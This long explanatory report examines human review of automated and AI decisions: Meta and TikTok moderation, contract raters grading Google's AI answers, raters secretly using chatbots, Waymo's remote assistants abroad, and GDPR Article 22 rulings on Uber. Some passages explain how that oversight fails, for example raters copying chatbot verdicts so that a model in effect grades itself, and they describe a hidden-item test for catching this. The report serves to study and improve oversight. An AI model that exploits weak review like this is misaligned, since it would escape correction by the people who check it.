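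Unlike appeals to a bank, these disputes can also be about something a reviewer wrongly allowed. Appeals Centre Europe accepts disputes about posts that a platform left up, as well as about removed posts and suspended accounts, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). A dispute can therefore catch a moderator's mistake in overriding the software, but only if someone saw the post and cared enough to challenge the decision.

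### Fewer moderators, more software

Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that Meta has paid moderators from companies such as Accenture, a consulting and outsourcing firm, to review posts and remove those that break its rules. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would rely less on contractors. Meta (2026) says it will introduce more advanced AI to enforce its rules over the next few years, once the systems consistently perform better than its current methods.

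Meta cites results from early tests to support the plan. The new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60 per cent lower. They also found 5,000 attempted scams a day that no review team had caught. They work in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages.

These are substantial improvements if they hold up, and people may not always moderate better than software. But Meta chose which tests to publish. It gives no sample sizes, and a 60 per cent reduction could mean a fall from 10 per cent to 4 per cent or from 1 per cent to 0.4 per cent. It also doesn't say how its review teams were working when it compared them with the AI. A team with 45 seconds per post and no account history is easier to beat than one with five minutes and the whole thread. Meta's example of an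 account takeover involves a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile, which look harmless one at a time. A moderator who could see all three together might also have been suspicious.

The number of moderators has fallen since then. Meta reported about 5,900 moderators for the EU in its latest DSA report, down 23 per cent from about 7,700 in March, according to Social Media Today. TikTok's total has dropped by 41 per cent since 2024, to 3,738, although Social Media Today notes that it added 64 people in the first half of 2026. The reports don't establish that AI replaced any of these moderators. In 2025, Meta had narrowed its proactive enforcement to illegal content and the most severe violations, which would reduce moderators' work even if the software had stayed the same.

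TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the first half of 2026, 94.1 per cent of them by software without any human review. That leaves about 6.1 million for 3,738 moderators, or roughly 13 removals each per working day. Their real workload must be much larger, because they also review posts they decide to leave up. The removal totals exclude those posts, so they don't show how much time a moderator has per post.

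Meta says that people will still make the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement, and that experts will train and evaluate the AI. If this happens, moderators will spend less time on obvious spam and more on cases that are hard for everyone. Time targets based on the old mix of cases would then be too tight, because a moderator who averaged 45 seconds per case when half the queue was spam can't keep up that pace once software has removed the spam.

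Some of this remaining work is less independent of the AI than it looks. An employee who hears an appeal against an AI's decision already knows what the AI decided, and people who see a wrong answer from a model often adopt it. Meta has also begun to use AI to estimate how much rule-breaking content remains on its platforms, which helps show whether its enforcement succeeds. If the AI that removes posts and the AI that estimates what remains both miss a new slur in Maltese, the slur will spread while the estimate stays low. To detect this, Meta would need Maltese readers to check a random sample of posts that neither system flagged.

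### Grading an AI model's answers

AI companies hire contractors to judge what their models write. A rater typically sees a question and one or more answers, and uses the client's guidelines to score the answers for qualities such as accuracy, clarity and safety. The work is closer to auditing closed cases than to moderation, and its value depends on whether the scores are right.

Google has bought contract review work from GlobalLogic, an outsourcing firm owned by the Japanese company Hitachi. Futurism reports that GlobalLogic contracted thousands of raters in the United States for Google's AI, at $16 to $21 an hour. One rater said she was under pressure to work faster while handling medical topics, including chemotherapy for bladder cancer. She imagined a patient sitting in a car after the diagnosis, searching for the text she was editing.

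Under an earlier instruction quoted by Android Authority, raters were supposed to skip a question if they lacked the critical expertise to judge it, for example in coding or mathematics. TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that GlobalLogic had withdrawn that permission. Raters were now supposed to judge the parts they understood and add a note that they lacked specialist knowledge.

The new rule has some justification, since someone with no medical training can still tell whether an answer is readable or addresses the question. But a fluent answer with the wrong dose may get a good score. Suppose a model answers 50 questions about chemotherapy and gets 10 wrong, but the rater recognises only two of the mistakes. Google would see an error rate of 4 per cent when the real rate is 20 per cent. The rater's note would prevent this only if somebody read it and left her accuracy score out of the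 total.

Google disputes how much influence raters have. In 2025 a spokesperson said that raters provide "external feedback" that helps measure how well its systems work but doesn't directly affect its algorithms or models. If so, one rater's mistake about chemotherapy doesn't train the model to give a wrong dose. The scores could still matter indirectly, because a company has less reason to fix its model's medical answers if raters find few errors in them.

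Google has also used better-qualified people. According to Business Standard (2025), it began building a team of "super raters" in 2023, employing writers, teachers and others with advanced degrees. Their expertise helps when it matches the task. A doctorate in history doesn't qualify someone to check a cancer treatment, so Google or its contractor still has to send each question to someone who knows the subject, just as Meta has to send each post to someone who understands its dialect.

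Smaller clients can buy human review almost as easily as they buy computing power. Businesses that use Amazon's cloud can add Amazon Augmented AI, which sends a model's outputs to people for checking. They can hire those people from vendors that Amazon recommends. According to Arends, the Dutch research centre SOMO found that such platforms do not appear to vet these suppliers' working conditions. A client who buys review this way may never learn how long the reviewers had for each case or what they earned for it.

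### Raters who use AI

A rater who has to judge an unfamiliar subject quickly can simply ask a chatbot. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to summarise medical abstracts. Using keystroke records and software that recognised AI-written text, they estimated that between 33 and 46 per cent of the workers had used a language model.

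In a follow-up with a larger group of colleagues, Veselovsky found that the rate of AI use was about 30 per cent when workers had no instructions about it. Asking them not to use AI and making copying and pasting harder roughly halved the rate. Later evidence suggests the habit persisted. In a survey that Zhang, Xu and Alvero published in 2025, 34 per cent of people on an online research platform said they had used language models to help answer open-ended questions.

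None of these people were GlobalLogic's raters, who are paid by the hour and have managers. The crowd workers were also writing text, which leaves traces that software can analyse. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, then clicks "A", leaves only the click. Veselovsky and colleagues' method would therefore miss much of the AI use by raters. Newer chatbots also write text that is harder to recognise.

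A client could check whether raters are copying from a chatbot by looking for mistakes that only a chatbot would make. It would have several popular models grade a few hundred answers, pick 20 that all the models grade wrongly but competent people usually grade correctly, and mix these into the raters' normal work. If most raters get 15 of the 20 right and one gets none, that rater is probably copying. The client would have to replace the 20 answers whenever the models improve.

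Ordinary quality checks could reward copying from a chatbot, because they treat agreement between raters as a sign of reliability, and two raters who consult the same chatbot will agree. If they consult a model from the same company as the one they are grading, the model is in effect grading itself. But a rater who uses a chatbot only to find a medical guideline, then reads the guideline herself, may do a better job than one who guesses. A complete ban on chatbots would stop both the copying and the searching, but only if the client could enforce it.

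Internal documents that WIRED described suggest that GlobalLogic was using its raters' work to train an AI that could rate answers automatically, Business Standard reports. The AI may replace those raters, some of whom feared for their jobs. With an automated rater, the client at least knows that an AI produced the scores and that people still need to check them, which it wouldn't know if a rater secretly used a chatbot.

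### When one client provides the work

Moderators and raters often see problems before the client does, such as a rule that produces silly results or a kind of question the model always gets wrong. Whether they report these problems depends partly on what they think will happen to them and their colleagues if they do.

Fortune (2025) describes a labour complaint by the Alphabet Workers Union, which organises employees and contract staff of Google's parent company. Levario, one of the leaders of GlobalLogic's super-rater team, had circulated a union survey on pay, benefits and other working conditions. GlobalLogic then introduced a new policy on workers' "social spaces", and Levario alleged that people who asked for better conditions were "intimidated or fired". The complaint doesn't establish that this happened, and the dispute concerned working conditions rather than the quality of Google's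 AI. But a rater who believes she could lose her job over a survey about pay will probably hesitate to tell the client that its guidelines are wrong.

In February 2026, the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet reported that Meta's smart glasses recorded intimate scenes. Staff in Nairobi at Sama, a Meta contractor, had been labelling such footage to train Meta's AI. They told Swedish reporters that they had watched users having sex and using the toilet, according to WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026). On 16 April, Sama told 1,108 employees that they would lose their jobs because Meta was ending a major contract. They had six days' notice, according to WeeTracker.

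The workers and Sama explain the loss of the contract differently. Grace told Arends that she and her colleagues had heard that Meta ended it because of the newspaper's revelations. On the night the revelations appeared, she said, Meta emptied the work queues by about midnight, and managers then began looking for the people who had talked. "If we find you, we are going to deal with you," she remembers them saying. Tech-ish's *Sama to Lay Off 1,108 Nairobi Employees After Meta Ends Major Contract* (2026) quotes Sama's more routine explanation, that "client programs evolve", and reports that Sama had tried unsuccessfully to keep the work. Neither Sama nor Meta replied to Arends before her article appeared.

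The timing makes the workers' account plausible but doesn't prove it. Meta might have left to punish the leak, to limit a privacy scandal, or for unrelated commercial reasons. The plan it announced in March to use fewer contractors doesn't show which reason is right, because that plan concerned content moderation and Sama's workers mainly produced training data. They labelled images and videos and reviewed recorded conversations (Techweez, 2026), so few of them were checking an AI's recommendations.

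Meta's motive may matter less to reviewers elsewhere than the sequence of events. Some workers spoke to reporters, and within two months more than a thousand people had lost their jobs. A moderator at another contractor who saw this happen could decide that silence is safer. Her manager has the same reason to keep quiet if one client provides most of the office's revenue. Even an honest internal report that the client's AI is getting worse may look like a risk to the contract.

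Contractors with other customers can be more independent of a platform. Ahmad writes that Cognizant stopped moderating for Meta partly because of bad publicity and partly because Meta's tight control kept it from moving into better-paid work. Cognizant could absorb the considerable cost of leaving because it sold many other services. Its moderators benefited less. In Hyderabad, Cognizant transferred most of them to another large contractor, and Ahmad writes that a new employer typically keeps the same surveillance and low pay.

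The European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* describes a tool that lets employees and other insiders at very large platforms in the EU anonymously report harmful practices, including in content moderation. A moderator employed by a contractor could use it to report a time limit that makes careful review impossible, without going through her employer or the client. Anonymity keeps her from being singled out, but she could still lose her work if the client responds by ending the whole contract.

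## Does it matter which country the reviewer works in?

Sama's workers in Nairobi had an outside employer and also lived thousands of miles from the people in the footage, so we can't use their case to separate the effects of outsourcing from the effects of distance. The two may be easier to separate at Waymo, where people in both the United States and the Philippines answer questions from the company's driverless taxis in America. Waymo has described to a US senator how it runs the two teams.

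Working abroad could affect an agent's answers. The agent may not know American roads, may receive the picture late, or may be working while their manager is asleep. Passengers' data also leaves the country, and American regulators and labour inspectors have less power over what happens to it and to the people who handle it. Each possible problem needs its own evidence, because fixing a slow connection won't help an agent who doesn't recognise a road sign.

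### How a Waymo car gets advice

Waymo confirmed at a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026 that it had agents in the Philippines, after Senator Edward Markey questioned its chief safety officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). Of the seven driverless-vehicle companies Markey had written to the day before, only Waymo had assistants abroad. Interiano (2026) told the senator in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, employs all of its assistants itself, in Texas and Pennsylvania.

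When a Waymo car requests advice, the system sends the request to an available agent qualified for that type of question. The question may be as simple as whether a passenger has left the car dirty or as hard as how to get round an obstacle. The agent usually answers within seconds and then takes a request from another car. A car keeps control while it gets advice, and it can reject or delay advice that conflicts with its sensor data. In one example from Waymo's letter to Markey, a car held back from a suggested route because it had detected a cyclist about to cross it.

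Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Roughly half are in two Philippine cities and the rest are in Arizona and Michigan. The unnamed "vendor partners" that help Waymo oversee the Philippine agents are probably contractors that employ them. The letter doesn't say who employs the American agents, so a difference between the two teams could come from the employer as well as the country.

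The teams' work differs too. Only a senior group in the United States, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions, talks to the police and arranges towing. Its members also have a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, though Waymo says they have used it only in training.

Agents attend lectures, watch colleagues and practise on recordings of real events. They must pass a test for each type of request and requalify every six months. Waymo checks applicants' criminal and driving records and tests them for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition. In 2025 an outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, spent several days at one of the centres and confirmed that Waymo followed an industry guide to remote assistance. The letter doesn't name the centre or give an error rate, although Waymo scores its agents on correctness and handling time and so presumably has an error rate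 for each centre.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

At about 7.55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, so Texas law required approaching drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop. Three other cars then drove past the bus, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

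The Waymo car sent a prompt that read "is this a school bus with active signals?" After a fourth car went past, an agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the Waymo car passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The car behind followed, and nobody crashed.

The software correctly stopped, but the agent's answer reversed that decision. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey later asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents with foreign licences are overseas, so the lack of a US licence seems an unlikely explanation. A delay can't be ruled out, but the bus was standing still with its stop arms out, so a picture a second old would probably have shown the same thing. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause, and its account doesn't describe what the agent saw.

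The case shows that an agent in the United States can give a dangerous answer, but it provides almost no evidence about which country's agents give more of them. If the two teams answered equal numbers of requests and the Philippine team were wrong twice as often, a mistake picked at random would still have a one-in-three chance of coming from the United States.

The Austin case is better evidence about the car's ability to reject advice. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous guidance. That protection can work when the car's sensors detect the danger, as they did with the cyclist. In Austin, the software sent the agent a question about the same signals that made the agent's answer dangerous. If the software couldn't interpret those signals, it had little basis for rejecting a wrong answer, whichever country the agent worked in.

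### Knowledge of local roads

People who have driven on American roads for years have probably waited behind many school buses, while a new agent in the Philippines may know them only from training. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey argues that a foreign licence can't replace an American one because the rules of the road will almost certainly differ. Waymo requires the agents to have a Philippine licence and says it trains them in local road rules.

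An American licence is also only a rough guide to this knowledge. States set their own traffic laws, and a driver who passed the test in Michigan hasn't been tested on Texas rules. Waymo has cars in six US cities but American centres in only two states, so many of its domestic agents must also be advising on roads they have never driven. Motional, another of the seven companies, exempts a few assistants from its licence requirement because a physical disability prevents them from getting one. It evidently thinks people can learn to judge a road scene without being able to drive through it.

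Local knowledge also matters more for some requests than for others. Anyone can see that a passenger has left rubbish on a seat, whereas a police officer's hand signals or a temporary sign at roadworks might confuse a newcomer. Waymo could give both teams the same recorded requests and compare their answers. If the Philippine agents did worse only on signs and signals, they would need better training in those. If they also did worse on dirty seats, the cause would more likely be their time limits, their equipment or how the contractor chose them.

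Language is another kind of local knowledge, and content moderators who lack it can make errors. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman who asked the Department of Transportation to investigate Waymo's overseas staff, warned that such workers "may not understand English". This is a reasonable concern about offshore review in general, but a weak one about Waymo, which requires upper-intermediate English. Carter also cited a fatal pile-up in California in October 2025, but the driver he blamed was inside the truck he was driving, so the crash is not evidence about advice from abroad.

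In the bank's case, a reviewer in Leeds might recognise the plumber's supplier from its vans and shopfronts. The bank could give the reviewer in Manila some of the same knowledge by showing him the supplier's entry in the company register. It would be harder to write down everything else a local person knows, such as which trades get busy when pipes freeze in January.

### Transmission delay

Waymo reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds between its cars and the American centres, and 250 milliseconds for the centres abroad. The senator's report lists figures from other companies. The last column here shows twice the one-way delay, except for Motional, which gave a figure for each direction.

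| Company and location of its assistants | Typical one-way delay | There and back |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility, Michigan | 100–140 ms | 200–280 ms |
| Waymo, Arizona and Michigan | 150 ms | 300 ms |
| Motional, United States | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | 380 ms |
| Nuro, United States | 200 ms | 400 ms |
| Waymo, Philippines | 250 ms | 500 ms |

The Philippine connection is the slowest overall, but delays at the domestic companies differ by up to 200 milliseconds, as much as those of Waymo's two teams. Waymo argues that the route through the network matters more than physical distance, and points out that its two American centres have the same delay despite being over 1,000 miles apart. Distance still sets a minimum delay, because light in an optical fibre takes about 60 milliseconds to travel the roughly 12,000 kilometres between the Philippines and the western United States. That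 could account for much of the extra 100 milliseconds.

A question and answer take a fifth of a second longer when the agent is in the Philippines rather than Arizona, and a car moving at 35 miles an hour travels about three metres in that time. The delay would be a serious disadvantage if the agent were steering, but Waymo's software brakes and steers the car while it waits for an answer. If the whole exchange takes five seconds, moving the agent to Arizona would shorten it by about 4 per cent. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

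Tesla has more reason to keep its assistants nearby, because in rare cases they may take direct control of a car, at no more than 10 miles an hour. All of them work in Texas or California.

Typical delays can also hide occasional, dangerously long ones. May Mobility's worst case was 500 milliseconds, although its assistants and headquarters are in Michigan. Waymo gave Markey medians but no worst cases, so outsiders can't tell whether long delays are more common on its Philippine connection than on its American ones. Waymo says its cars will find a safe place to pull over if they can't keep a stable connection. A regulator worried about delay could set a maximum and require companies to report how often they exceed it, which would also identify slow connections within the United States.

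The extra fifth of a second hardly matters for the bank, because the reviewer in Manila has almost five minutes per case. He wouldn't see the plumber's invoice even without the delay.

### Supervision and night work

The reviewer in Manila finishes his early shift at 7 a.m. Leeds time. If he emails the bank's policy team to ask whether a strange payment fits the rule, they read it at 9 a.m., two hours after he leaves. After a few weeks of late replies, he may stop asking.

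A night shift in Leeds would have the same problem, because the policy team would still be asleep. The bank can solve it in either city by putting someone with the authority to answer on the shift. Waymo says supervisors give its Philippine agents real-time support, and its own programme managers help check the quality of their work.

The time difference can even improve review by reducing night work. When it is 3 a.m. in Phoenix, it is 6 p.m. in Manila, so a company could cover the American night with people who slept the night before. Waymo doesn't say whether it assigns work this way, and its typical shifts include one from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Aurora's assistants all work in the United States, in 12-hour day or night shifts. A tired assistant in Texas might well make more mistakes than a rested one in Manila, but neither company has published error rates by time of day.

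### Data security and the reach of the law

Sending a case abroad for review usually lets someone there see personal data. Carter asked whether foreign staff could listen to or watch recordings of conversations inside the cars. Waymo told Markey that it encrypts its communications with the cars, requires agents to use monitored company computers and bans personal devices from the operations floor. It would also need these precautions if the agents worked in Arizona.

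In May 2025 Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas customer support agents to copy customers' data. Employees in the United States can take bribes too, but low pay may make a bribe more tempting, and an American prosecutor can more easily charge somebody who lives in the country. Paying an overseas team well would reduce the temptation but wouldn't make its members easier to prosecute.

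Laws on health and financial data generally allow foreign access on certain conditions. Under UK data protection law, a bank that lets a separate firm in Manila open British customers' files is making an international transfer. Unless the government has approved the destination country, the bank normally needs a safeguard, such as standard contract terms, and must assess the risks. HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, doesn't prohibit sending records abroad. However, private insurers in the Medicare Advantage programme must tell the government about offshore subcontractors that handle patients' data, and some states forbid offshore work in their Medicaid contracts.

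A US Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 deals with national security more directly. It restricts access from six countries (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) to large quantities of Americans' health, financial and location data, including access through contractors. The Philippines isn't on the list, so the rule distinguishes between foreign countries, whereas a requirement to keep staff at home rules out all of them.

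American regulators can demand Waymo's records wherever its agents work, because Waymo operates in the United States. They would find it harder to make an agent in the Philippines give evidence, and enforcing legal liability across a border is harder still. Carter argues that someone abroad could make a reckless decision without facing the consequences. Waymo says it immediately withdraws an agent's certification after a mistake, but the company controls that consequence.

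Reviewers are usually covered by the labour law of the country where they work. US inspectors can't inspect an office in the Philippines to check whether agents get their breaks. The client can write limits on working hours into the contract, but then somebody has to check that the contractor follows them.

### Comparing reviewers in two countries

Medicine has long used offshore review. American hospitals have sent scans taken at night to radiologists in countries such as Australia and India, where it was daytime, and had their own doctors read them again in the morning. The hospitals could then count how often the two readings differed.

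Those counts are a poor test of whether location matters. The morning doctor may have more time and newer information about the patient, and may already have seen the first reading. A disagreement also doesn't show who was right. Some of the overseas radiologists had trained and qualified in the United States before moving abroad, so even a perfect score would show only that American-trained specialists can work well from Sydney. Reading a scan from scratch is also a different task from checking an AI's recommendation.

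Neither Waymo nor Markey's office has published a comparison of remote assistance accuracy by country. Waymo could easily make one because it logs every interaction between an agent and a car. It would randomly assign requests to the two teams, except those that only the Event Response Team may handle, and have experts judge the answers without knowing which team gave them. If one team gave one wrong answer per 1,000 requests and the other gave two, Waymo would need about 23,500 answers from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

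Nobody outside the company can tell whether collecting that many answers would take a day or a year, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their assistants intervene. The published staffing figures give only a rough upper limit on the rate. Waymo's fleet drives about 24,000 miles an hour in total. If 70 agents spent 30 seconds on each answer and never paused, they could give 8,400 answers an hour, or about one for every three miles. The true rate must be lower, but it could be one answer every ten miles or one every thousand.

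Waymo calls the figure a trade secret and says the number of requests reveals little, since its software resolves most of them alone. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, believes companies keep quiet because the figure would show "how not-capable these systems really are", according to Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely*. Both explanations could be true. Waymo could address its objection by publishing only the number of answers its cars acted on and the share of those that were wrong at each centre.

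The bank could run a similar test by hiring one contractor with offices in both Leeds and Manila. It would have to make sure that the two teams had the same working conditions and the same pay relative to local wages.

### Safety, jobs and national security

Politicians tend to make several arguments against offshore assistants at once. SFist's *Some Waymos Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reports that at the February hearing, Markey called overseas influence on American vehicles a safety issue, then raised outdated information, cybersecurity and the jobs of taxi and ride-share drivers. These concerns need separate answers, because a rule that helped with one might do nothing for the others.

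The argument about jobs doesn't depend on who makes more mistakes. Keeping 35 posts in the Philippines filled around the clock takes about 150 people working 40 hours a week. A law could move those jobs to Arizona even if the number of errors stayed the same, but the law wouldn't help taxi drivers, whose work the cars would still replace.

On national security, Markey's letter to the companies warned that hostile actors could physically take over an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles", according to MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026). Direct control seems unlikely given Waymo's description of its system, in which the Philippine agents cannot steer a car. But an attacker could still send wrong answers to many cars at once, and the car in Austin acted on a wrong answer. Waymo automatically moves work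 to another centre if one loses power, but in a takeover somebody would first have to notice that the answers had changed.

The most specific federal proposal so far is in a road funding bill, the BUILD America 250 Act. It would require "all remote assistants, driverless operations dispatchers, and remote drivers" to be physically in the United States or one of its territories, according to Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026). The law firm Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* (2026) says this requirement probably reflects the concerns raised at the Senate hearing. The requirement applies to commercial motor vehicles, chiefly heavy trucks and buses, so it seems unlikely to cover Waymo's taxis.

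The bill would do little to guarantee a fast connection, because an assistant could comply while working from Guam, a US territory much closer to Manila than to California. Other provisions address skill and fatigue more directly. Assistants would need a licence to operate commercial vehicles, and time spent monitoring a driverless truck would count as driving time under the limits on drivers' hours, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

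A House committee approved the bill 62 to 2 in May 2026 (Office of Congressman Fong, *Fong Autonomous Trucking Framework Provisions Pass Committee*), but it had not become law by mid-November. After the Democrats gained seats in the midterm elections, campaigners urged them to abandon the bill over its broader transport policies. Rick Larsen, the committee's likely next chair, said he would not start from scratch (Streetsblog USA, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*, 2026).

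Markey announced his own bill on 31 March 2026, which would set standards for assistants' location and qualifications and for transmission delay, and require companies to report on their operations, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). He also asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate. Some companies already use location as a selling point. Bot Auto, a driverless truck company in Houston, has promised to keep its assistants in the United States, citing the resilience of American supply chains, according to FreightWaves' *Bot Auto commits to U.S.-based remote assistance operators*.

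California has gone further than Congress, but its rule is narrower than the one its legislators first considered. An earlier version of a state bill, SB 1246, would have required remote assistants as well as remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a California licence, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. It also called for one human worker for every three vehicles, so Waymo's 70 agents could have covered 210 cars. The bill's author, Dave Cortese, argued that staff based nearby could deal with ambiguous situations in real time. According to World Journal's *加州法案擬管制自駕計程車「出事須有人到場」業者稱形同遭禁*, an industry lobbyist objected that California was already about to require operators to answer emergency workers within 30 seconds and move a car within two minutes of an instruction. Those limits apply to the response itself, so an agent in Manila could meet them even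 if one in Arizona did not.

*California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (Moon, 2026) reports that the governor has since signed SB 1246, which will require remote drivers to be in the United States from 1 July 2028. In *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, Senator Dave Cortese's office summarised the version that the legislature passed. The summary mentions remote drivers, who must also hold a US licence, but not remote assistants. If the law keeps the usual distinction between the two, Waymo can continue using its agents in the Philippines, because they advise the cars and don't drive them.

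## When does the law count human review as meaningful?

Data protection law focuses more on what a person contributes to a decision than on where the person works, which the laws on remote drivers regulate. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

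Suppose a lender's software recommends rejecting a loan application and an employee confirms the rejection. If the employee's review is meaningful, Article 22 doesn't apply. If it is a formality, the decision is solely automated, and the lender has broken the law unless an exception applies. This is true even if the applicant could never have repaid the loan. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the applicant can give their side, contest the result and demand that a person look at the case.

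European regulators wrote in joint guidelines that a company "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement", as quoted in Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide by the Dutch data protection authority. Otherwise, a literal reading of "solely" would let any company escape Article 22 by paying somebody to press a button. The regulators expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data.

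The automated part of a process can itself be a decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that SCHUFA, a German credit agency that sold scores to lenders, makes an automated decision when it produces a score if the lender "draws strongly" on that score when deciding whether to offer a contract. Article 22 therefore still applies when a person makes the final decision but nearly always follows the score. The ruling worried public bodies that use software to choose whom to investigate. The Dutch tax ministry asked for advice about software that selects tax returns and benefit applications. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Advies artikel 22 AVG en geautomatiseerde selectie-instrumenten* (2024) accepted such selection where meaningful human review follows.

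### The Uber drivers' case

Courts have seldom had to decide whether a particular review was meaningful. In the best-known case, four drivers challenged Uber's closure of their accounts for alleged fraud. BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* explains that software called ERAF used dozens of rules to search for many kinds of fraud. Uber said two members of its operational risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to look beyond the software's information for facts that could confirm or rule out fraud.

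This procedure seems sound as described, because the reviewers were specialists who could reject the software's suspicion and had instructions to look for more evidence. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted the unanimous decision of two team members as meaningful human intervention, according to De Clercq. EU Law Analysis (2021) notes that the dispute was mostly about whether the decisions were "solely" automated.

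A different Uber judgment from early 2021 is easy to confuse with this one. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) quotes a ruling that annulled Uber's automated decisions about another group of drivers. Uber did not defend that case and the court ruled by default, so the judgment shows little about how much human review is enough.

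In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed with the District Court about three of the four drivers. It found that Uber hadn't explained how its employees had influenced the decisions, and it saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator reports that the court also had no examples or figures from a wider group of drivers to show that the risk team had contacted them after a temporary block and that Uber had then closed or restored their accounts based on that conversation.

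The remaining driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made it plausible enough to the court that a person had really intervened. An interview can reveal facts the software doesn't have. For example, a driver suspected of taking a detour to inflate the fare might explain that the passenger had asked to stop at a pharmacy.

The ruling therefore depended more on what Uber could show its reviewers had done than on what its protocols required. Yet contacting the driver does not by itself make a review meaningful. A company could phone every driver before closing the account, but if its reviewers have orders to follow the software, the call would make the review look better without giving anyone a chance to change the result.

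The court was not convinced that review by Uber's own employees in another EU country was meaningful. It did not object to where they worked or calculate how many errors they caught.

Because the three decisions were solely automated, Uber also owed these drivers an explanation of the logic behind them. Uber argued that explaining it would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. Jacob Turner, a barrister who advised the drivers' lawyer, writes for Fountain Court Chambers that the court found Uber's refusal was disproportionate to the harm that unexplained automated dismissals cause. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on this and two related judgments, expects great consequences for the right to an explanation. An explanation also helps test the human review, since a driver who knows why the software suspected him can ask whether anyone checked that reason.

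In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber still hadn't given two of the drivers enough information. ADCU, the drivers' union, put the penalty at €584,000, which is 146 days at €4,000 a day. The penalty was for failing to explain its decisions, so the sum doesn't measure how bad the review was.

### Accounts that nobody reviewed

The Dutch authority's fine of nearly €825 million against Uber in August 2026 concerns other decisions, made between 2018 and 2022. CNIL lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud, and temporary or permanent ones for low customer ratings. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them.

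Uber disputes part of this and has appealed. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, with 126 deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers only one year and excludes fraud suspensions, so it isn't the total number of drivers affected. PPC Land reports that the authority says Uber has since stopped the practice, and that the authority also fined Uber for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions.

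The authority found no human involvement at all, so the fine gives little guidance on how thorough a review must be. It gives more guidance on timing, since the authority's deputy chair said that a person should have looked at these decisions first. A driver who is automatically suspended on Monday loses that day's income even if a person carefully reviews the suspension on Tuesday. The District Court had been more lenient in 2021, when it thought a temporary block was too short to affect a driver significantly.

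The plumber's payment raises the same problem. The bank's software held her money before anyone in Manila saw the case, so even a perfect reviewer couldn't have made the hold a human decision. But delaying one payment for a night is much less serious than cutting off somebody's earnings, and a regulator might well not consider the delay significant.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may make decisions automatically. According to PPC Land, a company could meet those conditions even if a person could have made the decision instead. Companies that now pay for a token review would then have less reason to keep it, and some might drop it. This would be more honest, but it could also remove reviewers who do catch mistakes.

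Drivers are trying to extend Article 22 to smaller and more frequent decisions. In a collective claim against Uber, WIE International alleges that the company breaks the law by letting software set drivers' pay and assign rides. In 2021 the District Court decided that automatic ride allocation didn't affect drivers enough for Article 22 to apply. If the new claim succeeds, adding a reviewer to every ride would be an impractical response, because passengers would have to wait for each review.

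### What regulators expect of a reviewer

The Dutch data protection authority published the final version of its guidance in July 2025. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) says the guidance covers people, technology, process and governance, but leaves open what counts as a "decision" and when a decision affects someone substantially. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the final text says reviewers should consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs. The March 2025 draft explains in detail what this could mean in practice.

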